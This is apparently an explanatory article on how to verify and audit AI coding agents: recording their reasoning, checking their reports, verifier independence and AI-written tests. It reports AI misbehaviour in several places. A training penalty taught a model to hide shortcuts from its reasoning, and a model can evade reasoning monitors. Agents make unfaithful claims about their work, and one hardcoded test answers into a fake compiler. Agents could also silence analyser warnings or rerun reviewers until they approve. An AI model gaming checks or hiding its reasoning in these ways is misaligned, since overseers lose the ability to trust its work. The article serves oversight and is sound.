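Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means satisfying the scoring without doing the task as intended. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

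Someone searching the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. The penalty very likely caused the increase, because in a comparable run where it was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

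A model's reasoning is still worth recording. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes an experiment in which a weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning on coding tasks. This was far better at catching shortcuts than watching only the actions and results. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

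An auditor can therefore use the reasoning to find leads. If the planner wrote "24 hours will save storage, and PAY-31 doesn't say how long", the auditor has a strong reason to check the limit. The auditor learns very little if the planner didn't mention the requirement.

### Treating a statement as a claim

All this supports a simple rule: whatever an agent says about its own work is a claim, and somebody has to check it against the results that its tools returned. Khan and Kumar K S build this into their design. An agent can report a task as done, but the task becomes "verified" only through a check that ran after the last edit and used the changed files. For the payment code, the rule would work like this:

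| What an agent might write | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The test runner's output, from a run on the committed version |
| "I reviewed the whole change." | Tool results that contain every changed file |
| "A retry can no longer charge the customer twice." | Passing tests for a late retry and for two simultaneous requests, as well as the ordinary case |
| "I limited the keys to 24 hours to save storage." | The limit in the code, and any instruction about storage that the agent had read |

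The statement in the last row can't be fully confirmed. Tool results can show that the planner set the limit and had read an instruction to save storage, but not that it set the limit because of the instruction. The reasons an agent gives in a decision record can't be fully confirmed either, though people can still check the consequences the record names.

The tool results themselves must come from a recorder outside the agent's reach.

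A model can do much of the claim checking, which would take far too long by hand. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the session record up to that point, and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. The model checks each claim in the report and cites evidence for its verdict. In 409 reports with 2,356 claims, the detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the team simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

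The team scored the detector against their own annotations, and the instructions drew on conversations from the same collection, so the detector may do less well on another company's logs. It also missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. A check like this requires a saved session record.

### How much is worth keeping?

Some teams need only ordinary repository and build records of their agents' work. Azarang expects no benefit from more elaborate records when the model version is fixed, the prompts are stored with the code, the tools don't change, and the system retrieves no outside material while running. Under those conditions, the run configuration can't change without a new commit, so the commit's identifier also identifies the configuration. The argument concerns AI systems that a company releases, but it applies just as well to the agents that write a company's code.

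According to Azarang, OpenAI scheduled a 30 November 2026 shutdown of its services for storing prompt and agent versions, which leaves customers to keep these records in their own repositories.

Many coding agents don't meet the conditions, because they search the web or read tickets while they work. A company that uses a hosted model also has to trust the supplier to keep the version fixed. If it runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it can compute the digest itself.

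The shop's repository could show exactly how the planner was configured and still not show what it decided in a particular session, because the same configuration can produce different plans. An easy fix is to commit the plan along with the code. An auditor could then see from the commit history, without the planner's log, that the 24-hour limit first appeared in the plan.

Keeping every session in full takes little disk space. The raw logs of Khan's 45 sessions, which cover more than five months of work, took up 76 MB. A bigger problem is that the logs could leak the credentials in them. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 records, of which people had typed 44, 654 were messages from the agent, and 628 were inputs to its tools. Agents evidently repeat a secret once they have seen it, so deleting the prompt in which an engineer pasted a key may leave many copies behind.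 Someone also has to protect the full logs, and people need software to search them because the average session had about 2,300 records.

The filtered ledger that Khan and Kumar K S propose avoids the leak. A search found no credentials in it, and at 15 MB it was a fifth the size of the raw logs. But it wouldn't contain the reviewer's claim to have read everything or the test output, so nobody could use it to check an agent's report the way Yang and colleagues' detector does.

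Before the shop deletes its full logs on schedule, it could check the agents' claims against them. It would then keep each final report, the tool results that support or contradict it, and the outcome of the check, with any secrets removed. For the payment change, this might come to a few pages instead of four complete session logs. The effort makes sense for code that charges customers' cards, but for a change to a button's colour, the commit and the build server's test results would usually be enough.

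## What makes verification independent, and can independence be measured?

A session log can show that a second agent checked the builder's code. The check adds little if both agents make the same mistakes, so an auditor also needs to know how independent the second agent was. Engineers defined this kind of independence for human teams long before agents wrote code.

### Three kinds of independence

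IEEE 1012 is a widely used standard for verification and validation, the work of checking software against its specification and against what its users need. IEEE (2025), the engineering association that publishes it, lists IEEE 1012-2024 as the current edition. The standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA has the same three in its own software standard:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem.
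- Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organisation and decide for themselves what to test, how and when.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for checking.

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a report on the Space Shuttle's software, says that technically independent checkers need their own tools. If they have to share the developers' tools, they should test those tools separately, because a faulty tool could hide the same error from both teams.

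The weakest arrangement the report describes is "embedded" checking, in which the checkers work alongside the developers, report to the same level of management and use the same checklists. The committee barely counts this as independent. The advantage of embedded checking is speed, since the US Air Force had found that results take longer to reach developers when the checkers are further away.

The shop's reviewer agent is embedded in this sense because it runs in the builder's pipeline and works for the same engineer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the three kinds of independence to agents. The last column lists suggested records that would let an auditor check each kind.

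| Kind | What it means for agents | Where an auditor could look |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifier has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model | The verifier's session log and both model versions |
| Managerial | The builder's process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier | Permission settings and the history of the pipeline's configuration |
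| Financial, renamed "incentive" | The verifier's objective is not tied to the builder's success | The verifier's instructions |

For agents, technical independence has two parts. Context independence means that the verifier has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. Model independence means that the verifier uses a different model from the builder. A fresh session of the builder's own model has only context independence. If a different model reads the builder's explanation before it looks at the code, it has only model independence.

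A verifier can also inherit a mistake from an agent further up the pipeline. If the shop's reviewer receives the planner's plan, it will probably treat the 24-hour limit as part of the job, even though it never saw the builder's conversation. The shop should give the reviewer the original wording of PAY-31.

Managerial independence matters because a builder that controls the reviewer can rerun it until it approves a change. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a faulty change one time in five. If the builder submits that change five times and the runs are statistically independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An auditor therefore needs a record of every review, including rejections.

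A reviewer agent's incentives depend partly on how its instructions are worded. If it is told to "help get this change merged", it has the same goal as the builder. The original concern about money also applies to agents. If the whole pipeline has one spending limit and the builder uses most of it on retries, the reviewer may have too little left to read every file.

### Why separate teams were only a stand-in

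Companies follow these rules for organising the work in the hope that the second party will make different mistakes from the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that AI breaks this link between separate organisation and different mistakes. Two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same model. They would satisfy IEEE 1012's three conditions but could still miss the same faults.

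The connection was never reliable for people either. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used a two-program version for the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used one for signals.

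*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

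Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post about the experiment, estimates that two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

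The shared faults came from both universities. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked only whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that it is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from an unclear specification. One explanation they considered was that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

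The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Inexperience does not fully explain the shared faults, though, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several faults in common with others.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents. They used 23 models in five harnesses and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on the million inputs.

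If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, or 3.7 times as many. The ratio for the students was about ten, but the agents' lower ratio is not good evidence that they were more independent, because one very poor program distorts the comparison. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others together, which greatly raises the number of shared failures expected by chance. Without it, the expected number would be only about 31. The Rust programs alone failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected five.

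Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the program's 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle is far larger than the second, so the program can reject points that fit.

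Changing the language or the vendor often made no difference. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where each program had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A smaller group of faults came from the specification's ambiguous instructions for comparing angles.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not the circle mistake when two of them make it. Ron and colleagues take the result as strong evidence that the method is useful. For a company that wants a second opinion on one piece of code, the shared mistake is the more important result.

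This experiment compared agents as authors. A model that makes the circle mistake when writing code might detect it when reviewing code it didn't write, so the results don't show directly how well one agent checks another.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A larger study suggests that the missile program was not a special case. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest.

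On average, 65.9% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the share was 71.8%. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

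The choice of model had the largest effect on which tests the programs failed. The prompt had almost no effect, and even asking for an unconventional solution changed little. Telling a reviewer to be sceptical may therefore not make it independent, although the study tested prompts only for writing code.

Part of the overlap may come from differences in test difficulty rather than the models' habits. Some tests are harder than others in the same category, but the chance prediction treats them as equally difficult.

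*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

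Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. Some of this similarity could come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both answer a question correctly would be counted as making the same mistake if the key is wrong.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite tendency in code, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies measured different things, though. One looked at whether models chose the same wrong answer, and the other at whether they failed the same test. Better models have also since replaced the ones used in both studies. It is still unclear whether more capable models will be more independent checkers.

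Kim and colleagues also examined models as judges, using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge scored less accurate models too high because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. This setup is closer to a pipeline, where a reviewer that shares the builder's misunderstanding will approve the result.

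### The arithmetic of failing together

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical model of why separately written programs fail together. Ghanem applies it to a builder and a verifier. For a given task, let b be the probability that the builder introduces a certain kind of fault, and t the probability that the verifier misses such a fault if it is there. Both vary from task to task. The probability that a fault gets past both is:

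P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are averages over all tasks. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the verifier tends to be weak on the tasks where the builder is weak, and negative if it tends to be strong on them. Anyone who estimates the risk by multiplying the two average error rates assumes the covariance is zero.

Suppose that 90% of a company's tasks are easy and 10% are hard:

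| Tasks | Share | Builder introduces a fault (b) | Verifier misses it (t) | Fault escapes (b × t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Weighted average | | 0.058 | 0.17 | 0.0338 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.058 × 0.17 = 0.00986, so under independence 0.99% of tasks would ship with a fault. The true figure is 3.38%. The difference, about 2.4 percentage points, is the covariance.

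Ghanem calls the true figure divided by the predicted one the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = P(escape) ÷ (P(builder introduces a fault) × P(verifier misses a fault))

Here the ratio is 0.0338 ÷ 0.00986, or 3.4. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. This verifier would catch 83% of faults if they were spread evenly over all the tasks, but it catches only 42% of the builder's faults because most of them are in the hard tasks.

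The example requires only that the same tasks be hard for both agents. That is also true of people, and it is enough to explain at least part of what happened with the students. A shared model would probably raise the ratio further, because a model is likely to accept in review the kind of code it tends to write.

It follows that the verifier with the lowest average error rate isn't always the best choice. The table compares three verifiers for the same builder:

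| Verifier | Misses on easy tasks | Misses on hard tasks | Average miss rate | Tasks that ship a fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the builder is weak | 10% | 80% | 17% | 3.38% | 3.4 |
| Equally good everywhere | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.45% | 1.0 |
| Strong where the builder is weak | 30% | 10% | 28% | 0.94% | 0.6 |

The last verifier lets the fewest faults through, even though it has the worst average. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods could in principle let fewer faults through than methods that fail independently.

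The formula assumes that, for a given task, the builder's error does not influence the verifier. Context independence makes that assumption plausible. A reviewer that reads the builder's explanation may adopt the mistake the builder made in that run, and then more faults escape than the formula predicts. Model independence affects the covariance instead. In a small experiment by Sion and April, a verifier with a fresh context found more planted faults than the builder's own tests did, but switching to another company's model did not help further.

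### How to measure the ratio

Ghanem proposes a measurement that a company could make on its own agents, but reports no results from it. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The builder completes many tasks, and someone identifies the faults in its code without relying on the verifier.
2. Someone adds faults of the same kinds that did not come from the builder.
3. The verifier checks both sets, mixed with correct code so that it can't score well by rejecting everything.
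4. The company divides the verifier's miss rate on the builder's faults by its miss rate on the other faults.

The first step takes a lot of work. The builder in the example introduces a fault in 5.8% of tasks, so collecting 50 of its faults would take about 860 tasks. The people who identify them also have to find the faults that the verifier might miss, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of fault, because a verifier may be independent on memory errors and much less so on access rules. The company has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes either model.

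The result depends heavily on which faults the company adds in the second step. If those are obvious, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, the verifier will catch nearly all of them and the ratio will be high for almost any builder. A high ratio can also come from hard tasks rather than shared training. Running several verifiers on the same faults would help, because if one does much better than the others on the builder's faults, those faults were not too hard to find.

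*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs should fail together less than once in a billion hours, a test long enough to confirm it would take too long to be practical. A payment service has less extreme requirements, so a measured ratio could be useful.

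### What a builder and a verifier can share

Ghanem lists six things that can cause two agents to fail together. The shop's pipeline could share all of them:

| What they share | How it could affect the shop |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from public code that ignores simultaneous requests |
| Model lineage | The reviewer is a smaller model trained on the builder model's output |
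| Training procedure and vendor | Both prefer the style of code that the vendor's training rewarded |
| Prompts and tools | Both receive the same instruction to save storage |
| Method of checking | The reviewer judges the code by reading it, as the builder did |
| Basis for judgement | Both treat the planner's plan as the requirement |

Using a reviewer from a different vendor removes the third cause and part of the second. The training data may still overlap, since most vendors train on much of the same public code. Models sold under different vendors' names can also be related. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

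An auditor can examine the last three causes in the company's own records, provided those records include the prompts, tool settings and documents that each agent received. The first three depend largely on information that vendors do not disclose, so for them a measured ratio is better evidence of independence than the vendors' names.

### Why compilers, fuzzers and proof checkers are different

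Some checks don't involve a learned judgement about what code should look like. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of the language. A static analyser searches the code for specified kinds of fault without running it. A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs to find crashes. A proof checker checks that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic.

These tools can have faults, but they don't share the builder model's training. If the builder's code doesn't handle a value that can be missing, a compiler that requires code to handle missing values will reject it, even if the omission looks natural to a language model. Ghanem therefore prefers such checks to a second model wherever they exist.

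These tools cover little. A fuzzer that checks for crashes won't report a double charge, because the payment service keeps running normally. Somebody has to give the tool a rule, such as "each key leads to at most one transaction", before it can find the problem. The tool could then try many sequences of requests, including two at the same instant, and report any that break the rule. This could expose the fault in the shop's code that its tester agent missed.

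A proof checker provides independent verification even when the builder writes both the code and the proof that the code obeys a rule, because the checker accepts only valid steps, no matter who wrote them. A person still has to read the rule, since the builder could have proved something weaker than the company wanted.

An agent can also weaken a tool without changing the tool's code. Many analysers ignore a warning if the programmer adds a certain comment to the line, and an agent may add one to get a clean result. Managerial independence therefore applies to these tools too. The useful record for an auditor is the result together with the tool's version, its settings and any warnings that someone switched off.

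### Why none of them catches a wrong specification

Every check compares the code with something. If that something is wrong, a correct check will approve code that does the wrong thing. Suppose the shop uses the planner's plan as the specification, including the sentence that keys expire after 24 hours:

- The compiler accepts the code because the limit is a valid number.
- The fuzzer finds no crash.
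- The proof checker confirms that no retry within 24 hours creates a second transaction.
- A reviewer from another vendor agrees that the code follows the plan.
- Five separately written versions all delete the key after 24 hours, so the vote is unanimous.

The shop could fix this case by giving the verifier PAY-31 instead of the plan. But PAY-31 could also be wrong. Suppose a customer's card is declined, so they add money to the account and press "try again". The phone sends the same key, so the service returns the old result, "declined". This follows the rule that a retry never creates a second transaction, but the customer still can't buy the coffee.

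A verifier that compares the code with PAY-31 has no reason to object. NASA's standard assigns this problem to validation, which checks whether the requirements solve the right problem, while verification checks whether the product meets them. Sion and April similarly argue that verification against a specification can show whether the program conforms to it, but not whether the specification expresses what people wanted or whether its assumptions hold in real use.

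Agents can still help before anyone writes the code. A verifier writing tests for PAY-31 may ask whether a declined payment counts as a transaction. If several agents interpret the same sentence differently, their disagreement suggests that it is unclear. This check fails when all the agents misread the sentence in the same way, and agents can't decide what the shop wants. Sion and April would record such questions in a document that a person approves before the builder starts. For the declined card, the shop's managers would have to decide whether "try again" means a new payment, and their answer would become part of the requirement that every later check uses.

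## Do tests written by an AI give independent evidence about AI-written code?

Most teams judge AI-written code by whether it passes its tests, and an AI often writes those too. A test combines an input with an oracle, which determines whether the program's output is correct. The shop's tester agent chose a request sent twice as the input and "one transaction" as the oracle. A "pass" result alone doesn't show whether either choice was good.

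Sion and April describe three ways in which a builder's own tests can mislead:

- The builder fits the code to the tests it can see.
- The code and the tests share one misreading of the requirement.
- The code is correct, but the builder tested only the cases it thought of, so a later change can break the others without any test failing.

### Code fitted to the visible tests

A builder that can see the shop's test could pass it by storing only the latest key. In real use, another customer would often pay before the first one retried. The new key would replace the first customer's key, and the retry would create a second transaction.

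Researchers look for this problem by holding some tests back from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features that the specification already described. Agents passed almost all the visible tests but often far fewer of the held-out ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the parts didn't share the information they needed to work together.

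The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software steering the agent selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

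Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate tricks were rare, and some combinations of features were hard to build, so their term "reward hacking" is too strong for the whole gap. When they added visible tests for combinations, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Agents can also satisfy hidden tests without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), two agents rebuilt a data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests and see which failed, but could not read the tests. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161.

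In seven of the 12 runs, however, at least one of four main functions worked only in the demonstration page that the tests used. The library's own version was missing or unused. When the team disabled the unused versions, the scores stayed the same. *AgentSWE* also lists overfitting to the visible cases as a recurring failure of agents that build other agents.

An auditor needs to know which tests the builder could read and which it could run. A hidden test provides weaker evidence once the builder has run it fifty times and adjusted the code after each failure.

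### One misreading in both the code and the tests

The second problem can arise without any pressure to pass. If the shop's builder takes the 24-hour limit from the plan and then writes tests for its own code, it may add a test that checks that a retry after 25 hours creates a new transaction. The test passes and makes the suite look thorough, but it contradicts PAY-31.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much it matters whether the model has already seen the code. They used five models and three collections of Python exercises. The models wrote ten solutions to each exercise. The team kept those that ran but gave some wrong answers, dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each exercise.

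The models then wrote tests in two ways. In one, the model continued a conversation that already contained the faulty code. In the other, it started a new conversation with only the description of the exercise, as if writing the tests first. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written first. For each of the five models, the detection rate was 8 to 18 percentage points lower when the conversation contained the faulty code.

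Better prompts didn't close the gap. Models that saw both the description and the code did barely better than models that saw only the code. Asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code or check their own tests didn't help much either. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but those tests detected fewer faults.

Code coverage did not reveal the problem, because both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the lines on average. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests' expected answers were wrong, since tests written after the code often triggered the faulty behaviour but still passed. They did not check the expected answers directly.

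The exercises are short and most of the models are small, so the percentages may not carry over to a large codebase. Even in the better arrangement, the tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the team chose hard ones. The comparison is still useful because only the context changed.

Tests that match faulty behaviour can also make the fault harder to remove. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 real changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code.

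Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The model had to revise each test until it passed, as many test-writing tools do, which makes it hard for a test to reveal a fault. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed the misleading tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% would still fail at the end if the fault were fixed. An engineer who fixed such a fault would see a test fail and might undo the fix.

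A separate tester can repeat a misreading built into test tools it shares with the coder. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines a payment system that Claude models wrote for Dubray's own restaurant. The tests ran against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. The code and the emulator assumed the same wrong format for the reply to a repeated payment key, so the tests passed. A single probe of the payment company's own test service exposed the mistake, which meant that an entire recovery procedure could never have run against the real service.

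### Mutation testing and the cases nobody tried

Agents also leave gaps in their tests when they understand the requirement. Ma and colleagues found that in the six runs where agents had no access to the 222 hidden tests, the agents' own unit tests didn't cover clicks and other interactions. The delivered libraries failed between 33 and 74 of the hidden tests. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests were enough.

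Mutation testing can find such gaps. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the suite would also miss a real fault of that kind. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

The shop's payment code might contain these lines:

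```
1  if key in store and hours_since(key) < 24:
2      return store[key]
3  result = charge(card, amount)
4  store[key] = result
5  return result
```

With the tester's suite, four mutants of this code give these results:

| Change to the code | Result of the test | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Line 4 removed, so the service never stores a key | Fails | Killed |
| "Less than 24" becomes "more than 24" | Fails | Killed |
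| 24 becomes 48 | Passes | Survives |
| The time limit removed | Passes | Survives |

The score is 2 out of 4, or 50%, even though the tests reach every line. Both surviving mutants involve the time limit, which no test exercises. A test that sends a retry after 30 hours could kill them, but the tester has to decide how many transactions to expect. A tester working from the code will expect two. The suite will then kill all four mutants and score 100%, but it will fail if someone fixes the fault. If the tester works from PAY-31 instead, it will expect one transaction, and the original code will fail the test. The last mutant is closer to what the shop wanted than the original code is.

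A mutation score measures how sensitive a test suite is to changes in the code, not whether its expected results are correct, so somebody still has to compare those results with the requirement. Mutation testing also can't alter code that is missing. The payment service has no code for handling two simultaneous requests, so no mutant exposes that gap.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) avoided both limits by starting from correct programs and making mutants that each broke a stated requirement. Agents received detailed specifications of 165 applications and were asked to write complete test suites. Claude Opus 5's suites detected 55.5% of the mutants, GPT-6 Astra's detected 50.1%, and those of the other four models each detected less than 40%.

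The tests missed mutants mainly because they left out relevant combinations of inputs, rather than because the models misunderstood the specifications. In one application, for example, a command had to accept several files, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried it with only one and missed a mutant that ignored the second. When Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs from the same specifications, their code passed about 92% of the reference tests. Their own tests were also mostly valid, with at least 94% passing on the correct program.

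More tests help, but less than their number suggests, because similar tests catch the same faults. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, use a standard formula for the effective number of tests:

effective tests ≈ n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between tests in detecting a fault is 0.1, then 100 tests are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of tests is worth more than ten. In experiments on programming-contest problems, fault detection levelled off below 100% as the number of random inputs grew.

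Aiming new tests at the surviving mutants works better. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had a model write five initial test suites for each of four Python projects. The same model then received a list of each suite's surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. On average, the new tests killed 78% of the mutants that the initial suite had missed. Reaching 100% was impossible because some mutants behave exactly like the original program.

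### Fixing the evidence before the code is seen

Sion and April combine these ideas in a two-phase procedure. Before the builder starts, a person approves a Verification Contract, which states what someone must demonstrate before the software can be released. For each requirement, it lists guarantees that a test could disprove, the evidence needed for them, and any open questions.

The sample contract in their paper includes a payment requirement almost identical to the shop's. With the three parts of PAY-31 as its guarantees, the shop's contract might read:

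```
PAY-31  Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction

There are three guarantees. A repeat sent after the reply creates no second transaction (G1), two copies that arrive together create only one transaction (G2), and a repeat creates no second transaction however late it arrives (G3).

Evidence
  E1  Tests over generated sequences of requests
  E2  All mutants of the key check killed

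Open question
  After a declined card, is "try again" a new payment?
```

In the first phase, the verifier receives the specification, the contract and the names of the functions it can call, but not the code behind them. It writes its tests, and the pipeline then freezes them. A verifier working from G3 would probably test a retry after more than a day, because it has seen no mention of 24 hours.

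In the second phase, the verifier can read the code but can't edit it or change the frozen tests. It looks for mutants that survive and adds tests to kill them. If the verifier finds a fault, the builder receives the sequence of requests that triggered it, the result and the guarantee that the code broke. The builder doesn't see the test itself, so it can't tailor the code to pass that test. The verifier doesn't fix faults, because it would then be checking its own work.

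The final report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In the sample, a payment request times out, the retry creates a second transaction, and the report marks the requirement as violated. It also lists simultaneous retries across several servers as not verified, because the test environment could not reproduce them. A person makes the release decision.

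### What the experiment found

The contract and the report are illustrations. In their experiment, Sion and April gave the verifiers the specification directly. They used three small Python services, each with ten requirements. The first handled documents and payments, the second booked rooms and the third lent equipment. They wrote the first themselves and had models from Mistral and Qwen write the other two. Each service had a correct reference version and a set of seeded faults, with 46 faults across the three services. Each fault was one small edit to the reference version, and the edited code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden suite.

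Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder, and GPT-5.5 was the verifier from another provider. The experiment ran five times on each service, for 15 runs in all. The "false oracles" column gives the share of tests that wrongly failed the reference version. The last column counts the runs in which requiring every test to pass before release would have blocked a correct program.

| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Seeded faults detected | False oracles | Correct programs blocked (of 15) |
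|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, from the specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fresh verifier, same model, from the specification | 90.6% | 1.9% | 13 |
| Fresh verifier, same model, from the specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 11 |
| Fresh verifier, same model, specification first and code later | 95.4% | 0.7% | 14 |
| Fresh verifier, other provider, specification first and code later | 85.1% | 2.3% | 4 |

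The main comparison is between the builder and the same-model verifier that used both phases. Of the 46 faults, the verifier detected 11 more often than the builder's tests did, the builder's tests detected one more often, and 34 were ties. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). On the two services that other models wrote, the verifier detected seven faults more often and the builder's tests detected none more often, but all seven were in the booking service. On the lending service, both detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

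The difference came from faults involving interactions between features. In the payment service, each payment key belongs to a user. One seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged out, logged in again and retried could pay twice. A similar fault affected the markers used to page through results. The builder had written both features correctly but never tested them across sessions. Its tests missed these two faults in all ten chances, while the fresh verifier caught them in six.

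The builder's finished program passed all the visible and hidden tests in every run, so the experiment provides evidence only about the third problem, the cases that nobody tested. It can't show how well a fresh verifier catches a builder's real mistakes. The correct code may also explain why the verifier that saw the code did better than the one that didn't. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing the code was harmful, but they gave their models faulty code, which can lead a tester to expect the wrong answers. A company doesn't know in advance whether its code is correct, so it makes sense to settle the first tests before anyone looks at the code.

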